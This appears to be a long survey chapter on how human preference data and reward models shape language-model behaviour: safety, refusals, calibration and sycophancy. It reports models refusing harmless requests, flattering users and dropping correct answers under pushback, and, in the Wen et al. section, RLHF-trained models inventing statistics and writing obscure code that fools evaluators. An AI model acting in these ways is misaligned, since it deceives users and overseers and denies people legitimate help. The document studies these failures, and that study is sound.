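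Reward models mostly score text by language models, so the last column is more relevant to training than the student results are. All four judges did better on model-written solutions, where the errors were more alike and easier for a separate language model to predict. The better results don't seem to come from a shortage of errors, because the experts marked 328 passages with errors in the model-written solutions and 278 in the students'. The judges still gave a different mark from the expert on 32% to 63% of the model-written solutions.

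The high human agreement depends on the task. Both people applied the same marking scheme to one solution at a time, and the scheme specified how many points to deduct for a missing condition. An annotator who is asked only which of two solutions is better has no such scheme, and may reasonably prefer a clear explanation with a small gap to a complete but confusing one. A reward model trained on many such choices will learn to score solutions highly despite gaps.

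### When only the answer earns a reward

In mathematics, developers can avoid preference labels by rewarding a model whenever its final answer is right. This removes the annotator's taste from the reward but leaves the reasoning unchecked. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured how such training affects the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

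Their first measure is of whether the model uses the reasoning. They cut the text off after k tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability p(k) that it gives the answer it would have given after all T tokens. Causal importance is then

(1/T) × sum over k of the divergence between p(k) and p(T)

where the divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities. If the model has in effect settled on its answer before it starts to reason, every p(k) is close to p(T) and causal importance is close to zero.

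Their other measure is sufficiency, or whether a reader could follow the reasoning. They delete any explicit mention of the answer from the reasoning and give what remains to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle with automatic answer checks. Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a matrix-manipulation task, the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan while accuracy rose. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

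A small model may be able to solve many of these puzzles without written reasoning, and both measures reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. One remedy is to train the model beforehand on a small set of good worked examples, which raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them and left accuracy about the same.

Neither measure tests validity. GPT-4o-mini could reach the same wrong answer twice, and the flawed derivation would probably count as sufficient because any reader would conclude from it that the minimum is 4. The experiment does show that a reward for right answers can improve the answers without improving the reasoning. The same should be true of preference labels from annotators who look mainly at the final answer.

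### Proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians can establish validity without asking anyone which proof they prefer. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a small program at its core that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. To check the answer to the example problem, someone would first write a statement equivalent to:

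for all real numbers x and y, if x > 0, y > 0 and x + y = 1, then 1/x + 1/y ≥ 4

Lean would not accept line 4 as a proof of this, because the value at x = y = 1/2 proves nothing about other values of x and y. With the extra line about xy, the argument can be turned into a proof that Lean accepts. The argument's tone and layout make no difference, nor does whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

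People still have to check whether the formal statement is the one they meant. If someone typed 3 instead of 4 in the statement above, Lean would accept a valid proof of it, but the proof would not answer the original question. Even the version with 4 establishes only that the expression is never below 4. To show that 4 is the minimum, someone also has to show that the expression equals 4 at x = y = 1/2.

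A similar slip is harder to notice in research mathematics. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from the theory of quantum computing, concerns polynomials whose values stay between 0 and 1 when every input is 1 or −1. Roughly, it states that if the values vary enough, at least one input must have a substantial influence on them. The required influence may depend on the polynomial's degree and on how much its values vary, but not on the number of inputs. If a formal statement let the required influence shrink as the number of inputs grew, it would be easy to prove, because some input always has at least the average influence. Lean would still accept the proof, and only someone who knew the conjecture could notice that it was the wrong theorem.

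Developers can also prove that a program meets a formal specification, but such a proof doesn't show that the specification is complete. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

Most arguments in ordinary language have no formal version to check. To test whether the conclusion of a legal argument follows from its premises, someone would first have to define words such as "reasonable", and the two sides may disagree about those definitions.

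## Safety and refusals

Annotators can make many safety judgements without looking anything up or checking a proof. They can usually see within a sentence or two whether a response insults the user or declines to answer. Reward models also learn such differences easily. Malik and colleagues list their best results for 18 combinations of backbone and training data, with scores from 78.4 to 92.0 on safety and from 57.9 to 71.6 on mathematics.

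Other dangers aren't visible in the text. Suppose a user asks how to preserve green beans in jars. One response recommends boiling the sealed jars in water, and the other recommends a pressure canner. Both are friendly and detailed, and neither is a refusal. But boiling water isn't hot enough to kill the spores that cause botulism, so the simpler method could poison someone. An annotator who doesn't know this might well prefer the response that recommends it.

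Annotators who label a response as safe or unsafe may be recognizing a harmful request, applying a developer's written policy, or predicting whether the response would hurt someone. Ordinary annotators can often recognize a harmful request. Applying a policy consistently takes training in that policy, and predicting harm may take a specialist, if anyone can do it reliably. The request about beans is harmless and the bad answer probably breaks no content rule, so an annotator would have to predict the harm to label that answer unsafe.

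### Datasets that reward opposite behaviour

Annotators may recognize a harmful request and still want the model to fulfil it. Movva and colleagues extracted the differences between responses that predict annotators' choices and found that datasets conflict on this point. The table shows how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, in percentage points, with length held constant.

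| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |

The features come from separate analyses, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable, but their directions clearly differ. One likely reason is that LMArena's voters judge answers to their own requests, which they presumably wanted the model to fulfil, whereas HH-RLHF's harmlessness annotators were deliberately trying to provoke harmful responses.

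Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal from the LMArena data, 8.8% of the total, and voters' preference for sexual content didn't change. Annoyance at explicit refusals therefore doesn't explain that preference.

The Tulu labels come from GPT-4o, so a language model's judgements can also favour compliance. Malik and colleagues trained five backbones separately on Tulu and Skywork data, and each Tulu version scored 5 to 9 points lower on safety than its Skywork counterpart. The Tulu versions still scored at least 78, perhaps because other pairs in the mixture, or the backbones themselves, favoured refusing.

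### Reversing a thousand labels

To repair the LMArena data, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs, selecting those in which one response most clearly refused and the other produced unsafe content. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the modified data. Its safety score on RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its accuracy in other domains stayed within the margin of error.

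The original reward model scored 8.9% on the safety prompts, where the right response is always a refusal. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had learned from the LMArena votes to rate refusals lower than other responses. The repaired model did better than guessing but remained far below the leading reward models, which score above 90%.

The same relabelling changed the ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the Elo scale, roughly enough to go from winning half its comparisons against an opponent to winning 66%. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points.

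The repair worked because the problem was easy to see. The examples that Movva and colleagues print are mostly sexual or crude fiction, and the voters surely knew what they were choosing. Reversing their votes replaced their standard with the researchers' own, which some developers would not share. For example, one refused request is for a mock interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers, and some would allow it as dark humour. The experiment doesn't test whether a reward model can recognize dangerous technical advice, or whether the repaired model also favours needless refusals.

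### Safety features inside a reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety-related features inside reward models instead of in the text of responses. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, then trained a sparse autoencoder to break the models' internal states into 16,384 features. They selected the features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected responses and had GPT-4o rate each one's relevance to safety. In a separate check on 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human annotators more than 80% of the time.

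They kept 32 features with the top rating. Some are more active in chosen responses, such as one for refusing to give illegal guidance, and others in rejected responses, such as one for insults. Each training pair then gets a score:

(safe − unsafe activity per token in the chosen response) − (safe − unsafe activity per token in the rejected response)

A high score marks a pair that teaches the reward model to prefer safe responses. A low score marks a pair whose label may be wrong. To test the scores, Shi and colleagues changed the labels of some pairs, or removed pairs, and retrained the models. These are results for the 3-billion-parameter model on the original RewardBench:

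| Change to the training data | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Reverse 5% of labels at random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Reverse 5% selected by the reward model's margins | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Reverse the 5% with the highest safety scores | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Remove the 4% with the lowest safety scores | 96.5 | 90.9 |

Reversing the preferences in the pairs with the highest safety scores greatly reduced performance on safety but did not harm ordinary chat, so the features identify the pairs from which the model learns about safety. With a smaller model, reversing pairs chosen by GPT-4o-mini left safety performance almost unchanged.

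The benefit from cleaning the data is less certain. Removing low-scoring pairs raised the safety score by 1.6 points, but small changes in this test can be noise. For the smaller model, randomly reversing 0.5% of the labels also appeared to improve safety by 0.9 points. Still, the larger model's score was above its starting value at all five removal rates tested, from 2% to 10%.

In another test, Shi and colleagues took a feature that is active in text that refuses harmful activities or discourages violence, and multiplied its activity by five. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary pairs, so the feature affects the score mainly when safety is at issue. The test shows that the reward model detects this kind of language, but does not show that it can predict harm. The bad canning advice contains no insult, crime or refusal for such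 features to detect.

The features can also favour a refusal for its wording, even when refusing is the wrong choice. One user asked how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The chosen response suggested dark descriptions, and the rejected one refused to help with poisoning living beings. The label is right, but the pair's score is −1.39. Removing pairs like this during cleaning would remove evidence against needless refusals. The scores aren't consistently wrong, though, since a similar pair about stabbing an opponent in a video game scored 2.66.

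### Applying a written policy

Developers can give annotators written instructions about what counts as unsafe, to keep labels from depending on the annotators' own tastes. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied how people interpret such instructions. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations and safety experts supplied reference labels. Annotators had to judge only the chatbot's response, because users had often written something harmful on purpose.

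For each annotator, the researchers fitted simple rules that predict an "unsafe" label when certain elements occur together, such as a false claim by the user and a change of subject by the chatbot. They compared these rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some annotators had marked safe responses as unsafe because of what the user had said, a misunderstanding of the task that better training could correct.

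Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting the user, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such responses safe, but the instructions were unclear about whether deflecting was enough. More training in the same instructions wouldn't settle this, and somebody would have to decide on a rule.

Demographic groups sometimes gave different majority answers, which a single majority vote across all annotators hides. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. College-educated annotators labelled a suggestion to drink tea for a cough unsafe, but those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

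Despite these examples, group membership doesn't explain most of the disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographic traits only weakly predicted ratings in the same dataset. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24 overall, so annotators must also have disagreed a lot within each group.

Using language models as labelers doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs and weapons, and any two disagreed on 10% to 20% of them.

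Annotators can also give reasons alongside their preferences. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) tested this with simulated agents rather than chatbots. Preferences alone taught the task efficiently but had no obvious advantage for safety over other kinds of feedback. Adding people's justifications for their choices made the agents safer. Annotators can use a justification to say that a response was unsafe, which they can't do by only choosing between two responses.

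### Predicting harm

A food-safety specialist would immediately notice the bad canning advice, because the danger is well established and hardly depends on who asks. Specialists find it much harder to predict harm that depends on the user. Jafari and colleagues asked their three psychiatrists to rate the severity and likelihood of potential harm from a response. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was only 0.19 for severity and 0.16 for likelihood. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings would raise reliability to 0.41 and 0.37, which is still low for decisions about safety.

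Some of this may be because the ratings varied little: one psychiatrist's average was above 4.7 out of 5 on both harm scales. But the psychiatrists also barely separated severity from likelihood, as the two ratings had a correlation of 0.91. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance, even though they could know far more about a patient than a single message reveals.

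The psychiatrists also disagreed about whether a cautious response is safe. One first considered whether a response could hurt someone, while another worried about a response "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat" and never seeks help. A refusal could therefore be the more harmful response in a pair, even though it contains nothing dangerous.

A developer deciding whether to refuse also has to consider everyone who might send the same request. Suppose a fraction p of them would use the answer to cause harm H, a refusal would prevent this, and each of the others would get a benefit B from the answer. Refusing is then better on average if

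p × H > (1 − p) × B

If p is one in 10,000, the harm has to be about 10,000 times as large as the benefit to one user. An annotator comparing two responses can only guess at these quantities, and the label doesn't record the guesses.

### Refusing too much

Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model declines a request it should have answered. Ordinary safety measures miss it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a classifier that looks for harmful text, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, will correctly label a needless refusal as safe. RewardBench 2 has a similar limitation. One of its safety items asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the response marked correct is a refusal that mentions infection and scarring. A hobbyist might reasonably prefer a response that gives the instructions, but a reward model with that preference would be scored as wrong.

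Researchers therefore test models on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Even then, refusals are hard to count. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a search for typical refusal phrases with judgements of the responses, on a mix of harmless and harmful prompts. The phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but the judged rate was 20.9%, because the model often apologises first and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the judged rate was 11.5%.

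A refusal may also come from outside the language model. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult harmless prompts, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Preference training could change only the model's own refusals, about a quarter of the total.

Older tests of over-refusal have become too easy for current models, but models can still refuse harmless requests on specialist subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the benign ones 91.7% of the time, though there were only 12 of these, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of all the prompts and DeepSeek R1 refused none, so both also answered nearly all the borderline ones. The refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro rose from 0.6% to 86.7% when the researchers changed how they framed the prompts. A refusal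 rate, high or low, doesn't show that a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

A dataset needs both harmful and harmless requests to teach a reward model this distinction. Suppose a refusal adds w to a response's score, plus a further v if the request is harmful. As with correctness and tone, harmful requests alone determine only the sum w + v, so a reward model could fit them with v = 0 and score refusals higher for every request. If annotators prefer the refusal for 88% of harmful requests but only 12% of harmless ones, w must be about −2 and v about 4. The reward model then scores refusals higher only for harmful requests, provided that it can tell them from harmless ones.

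The style of a refusal also affects people's choices. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than responses that explained something or redirected them. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people preferred general information without actionable details to an outright refusal, whatever their reason for asking. Users with malicious aims reacted worse to refusals than users with innocent ones, so low ratings are poor evidence that a refusal was wrong. Some votes against refusals in LMArena may have been votes against curtness rather than refusal itself. If a pair offers only a curt refusal and full compliance, the annotator can't choose a helpful partial answer.

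## Honesty, calibration and agreement with the user

Honesty depends on what the model represents as true, so the same false sentence can be a mistake or a lie. The annotator can't tell which, and a standard reward model has to give both the same score because it receives only the prompt and the response.

A dishonest answer can be true. If a model represents Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president but outputs "Ramaphosa" because the user seems to expect it, an annotator who cares about accuracy will rightly prefer that answer to the honest answer, "Zuma".

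Annotators can reward only visible signs that tend to go with honesty, such as admitting ignorance, expressing doubt, or disagreeing with a user who is wrong. A model can learn to show these signs without being honest. For example, because people like modesty, it can learn to express doubt about something it represents as certain.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

Doubt is the easiest of these signs to measure. A model's stated confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

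| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of answers, which gives 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points. If the model had given 69% confidence for every answer, the error would be zero, because 69 of the 100 answers are right. But its confidence would then not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

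A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Honesty requires its output to match what it represents internally, so a model that is internally overconfident and reports that confidence accurately is honest but badly calibrated.

A single preference pair can't show whether a model is calibrated, because "70% sure" is neither right nor wrong about one question. An annotator who knows the answer could still favour high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, but training on those preferences may not produce calibration. If the reward adds the stated confidence c when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.7c − 0.3c = 0.4c, which is highest at c = 100%. The model would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

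The Brier score avoids this by penalizing the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.30 for a stated confidence of 100%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.21 for 70%, so stating the true probability is best. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model became well calibrated when trained on mathematics problems with Brier-type rewards. These rewards require a gold label for every answer, which preference data don't contain.

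### How preferences treat doubt

Responses that express doubt often lose in preference data. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, a response that expresses uncertainty or deflects the question is 14 percentage points less likely to win, with length held constant. Giving advice directly instead of asking a clarifying question raises the chance of winning by 7 points. On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer raises it by 8 points.

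The pattern doesn't hold in every dataset. In PRISM, where many conversations are about contentious subjects, a response loses 8 points for asserting definitive opinions, but 14 for declining to give a personal opinion. In Community Alignment, making an answer depend on the user's circumstances has almost no effect.

The HH-RLHF feature combines honest doubt with evasion, so the annotators may have been penalizing unhelpfulness. The analysis left out questions with objectively correct answers, so its figures mostly concern advice and opinion. They don't show how annotators would treat "I don't know" in reply to a factual question that the model can't answer. But a reward model might not distinguish these cases, and Movva and colleagues warn that it could learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether.

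In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score out of 10 to the responses in the original RewardBench. They then compared two copies of the same response, one with a score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, even when the benchmark marks the response as the worse of its pair. The copies differed only in their confidence scores, so accuracy and helpfulness can't explain the result. Fein and colleagues found a similar bias in newer reward models.

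Language models seem to pick up the same bias. Leng and colleagues asked two models for their confidence on common-sense questions. Before preference training the scores were spread out, and afterwards they clustered near the top of the scale. In another experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning generally made models more accurate but worse calibrated.

To correct this, Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to favour high confidence in chosen responses and low confidence in rejected ones. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama's calibration error on school mathematics by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. The method needs no gold labels, so it ties confidence to people's preferences rather than to correctness. If annotators rejected a correct answer because it was curt, the reward model learns to favour low confidence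 in that answer.

### Agreement in the preference data

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user said they liked it or had written it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

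"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examines whether human feedback might be responsible for models' tendency to agree with users. The study used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF by 23 features, then predicted the annotators' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

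Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both the user's claim and the response. The model rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The last column below is calculated from their figures and excludes ties.

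| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equal | Agrees less | More agreeable response wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate. For valid factual claims, people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 14 to 15 percentage points in HH-RLHF and LMArena and by 4 points in Community Alignment.

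Their conclusion fits LMArena less well. The largest margin they list for it, 23.4 points, is for invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, where the user needed correcting. The same margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. LMArena's voters judge replies to their own messages, and some may have voted for the reply that took their side. But Community Alignment's annotators also started their own conversations, so this can't be the whole explanation.

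### From a small bias to a large one

Training can turn a modest bias in the labels into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the conditions for this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time before training, and the reward model scores every endorsement 1 point higher than every correction. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by τ, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by exp(1/τ). The rate rises to 40% at τ = 1, to 65% at τ = 0.5 and to more than 99.9% at τ = 0.1. If the model never endorsed the claim before training, the rate stays at zero.

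Even when annotators usually prefer agreement, the resulting reward can score corrections higher on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average gap in score depends on the average log-odds of agreement beating correction. Suppose annotators compare one agreeing response with each of ten corrections. They choose agreement 60% of the time against nine of them, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, an unusually good correction. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average score.

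Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

With best-of-N sampling, a larger N made sycophantic answers more common on prompts where the reward models scored agreement higher, and rarer on the others. The responses used to measure the gap were written on instruction, so the 30% to 40% figure may not apply to what a model would write without such instructions.

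*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because agreement is easy to see and correlates with perceived quality. The prompts on which correction scored higher count against this general claim. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. But to apply that penalty, a developer has to know which of the users' claims are false.

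### Where in training sycophancy appears

If preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, it should rise sharply when preference training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and after preference training.

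| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Shares the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was present before that stage. Human preferences could still have contributed to it, because much of the fine-tuning data was written by language models that had already been through preference training, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The preference stage is also a poor test of the effect of human preferences, at least for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, because most of their preference labels didn't come from people.

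When sycophancy appears during training also depends on its type. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", with dropping an answer after the user objects. Every pretrained model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But the three they could test in conversation mostly kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason. The fine-tuned versions dropped their answers more often, even before preference training.

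Preference training can still have a large effect on sycophancy, even when the preference pairs contain none. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 different ways. OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. A user corrected a fact in only 11 of its roughly 260,000 preference pairs, and none of these showed the model giving in.

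In about half of those pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed gave 0.6%. OLMo 3 had apparently learned this tendency of the larger model from responses that never displayed it, much as a reward model can learn to favor a generator's formatting. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect, so a developer couldn't have solved the problem by reading the data and deleting bad examples.

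Tülu 3's rate fell slightly during preference training on its original data, which included responses from many models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

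The fuller account describes a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment is that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the new reward, so we can't tell how much of the change the buttons caused. The buttons also rate one response at a time instead of comparing two. Still, a thumbs-up, like a preference label, records approval before any advice has had time to work or fail.

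More user feedback before the release didn't help. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't include one for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' response. It has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

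### Persuading the evaluator

A model can also please people by making its wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to do this in ordinary training, without any instruction or reward designed to produce deception (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*).

One task was answering questions about long reading passages. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to each question and wrote an argument for its choice. The gold labels for this task came from readers without a time limit. The other task was competition programming, which used a coding model of the same size and took its gold labels from full sets of unit tests.

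Wen and colleagues trained the models with three rewards. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of individual arguments and another on LMArena's pairwise votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest unit tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests.

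They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct judgements. The evaluators had three minutes per reading question and ten per program, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
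|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of single arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, LMArena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false-positive rate rose by as much as 24.1 points on the reading questions and by 18.3 on the programs. Only the LMArena row shows the effect of pairwise preferences, and its rise of 23.5 points is almost as large as the largest. After training on judgements of single arguments, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance.

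The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers, selected supporting fragments of the passage and made up more convincing evidence. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of economic statistics the model had invented. The trained coding model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own. One wrong program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

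Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Nor does the gullibility of a few people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, correctness improved and false positives rose much less. The reward must therefore have caused most of the problem.

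The most obvious objection is the time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read properly in three minutes. The limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increase by itself, but evaluators with an hour, which no group in the study had, might have caught most of the false arguments. Giving more time to the people who supply the training labels may still not be enough, because the judgements of single arguments came from people without a time limit. Wen and colleagues also tested only small models and didn't compare evaluators of different skill.

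The experiment doesn't show that the models lied, because a model that invents a statistic to support a wrong answer may internally represent that answer as correct.

### Teaching honesty through conduct

Developers might argue that they can teach a model honesty without seeing inside it. They can reward it for admitting ignorance, correcting users and standing by right answers. They can also write down the principle behind these cases, in the hope that the model will apply it to new ones. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this. Before the text that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, they added a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Best-of-N sampling then produced more truthful responses than with the unmodified reward model.

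A written principle does little to prevent behavior that training rewards. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company trained the GPT-4o update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

Well-meant values can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an LLM judge reward agreement. They trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasized or played down each value. Emphasizing these values made inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more common. Emphasizing randomly chosen values sometimes made it more common and sometimes less.

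To find out whether a model has learned honesty or only its outward signs, researchers have to compare its statements with other evidence of what it represents as true. Sharma and colleagues did this with 15 famous poems. They first checked that each assistant could name the poet, then asked it to analyse the poem in a prompt that credited someone else. The assistants often repeated the wrong name without correcting the user. An annotator who saw only that analysis could not have told that the assistant was able to name the real poet.

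Even then, the model might have updated on the user's claim, which is some evidence. Yao and colleagues therefore measured each model's confidence in its answer, using the probabilities it gave the options before any objection. If a model is weighing evidence, "I think the answer is B" should change its less confident answers more often than its more confident ones. Qwen2.5 Instruct fit this pattern, switching on nearly all of its least confident answers but only about a quarter of its most confident ones. OLMo 2 switched on all of its most confident answers, which looks more like compliance with the user than a response to evidence.

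A model that rarely switches answers isn't necessarily better calibrated. Fine-tuning and preference training made the models in this study much less likely to switch, but their accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four tests. They were therefore less likely to abandon a right answer because of a wrong suggestion in the prompt, but also less likely to accept a correction when the user was right.

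Researchers can also look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activations. Wen and colleagues trained a probe that almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The probe did little better than chance on wrong programs from their own model. The probe may have missed a sign of deception, or the model may not have represented those programs as wrong.

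## Usefulness and quality of writing

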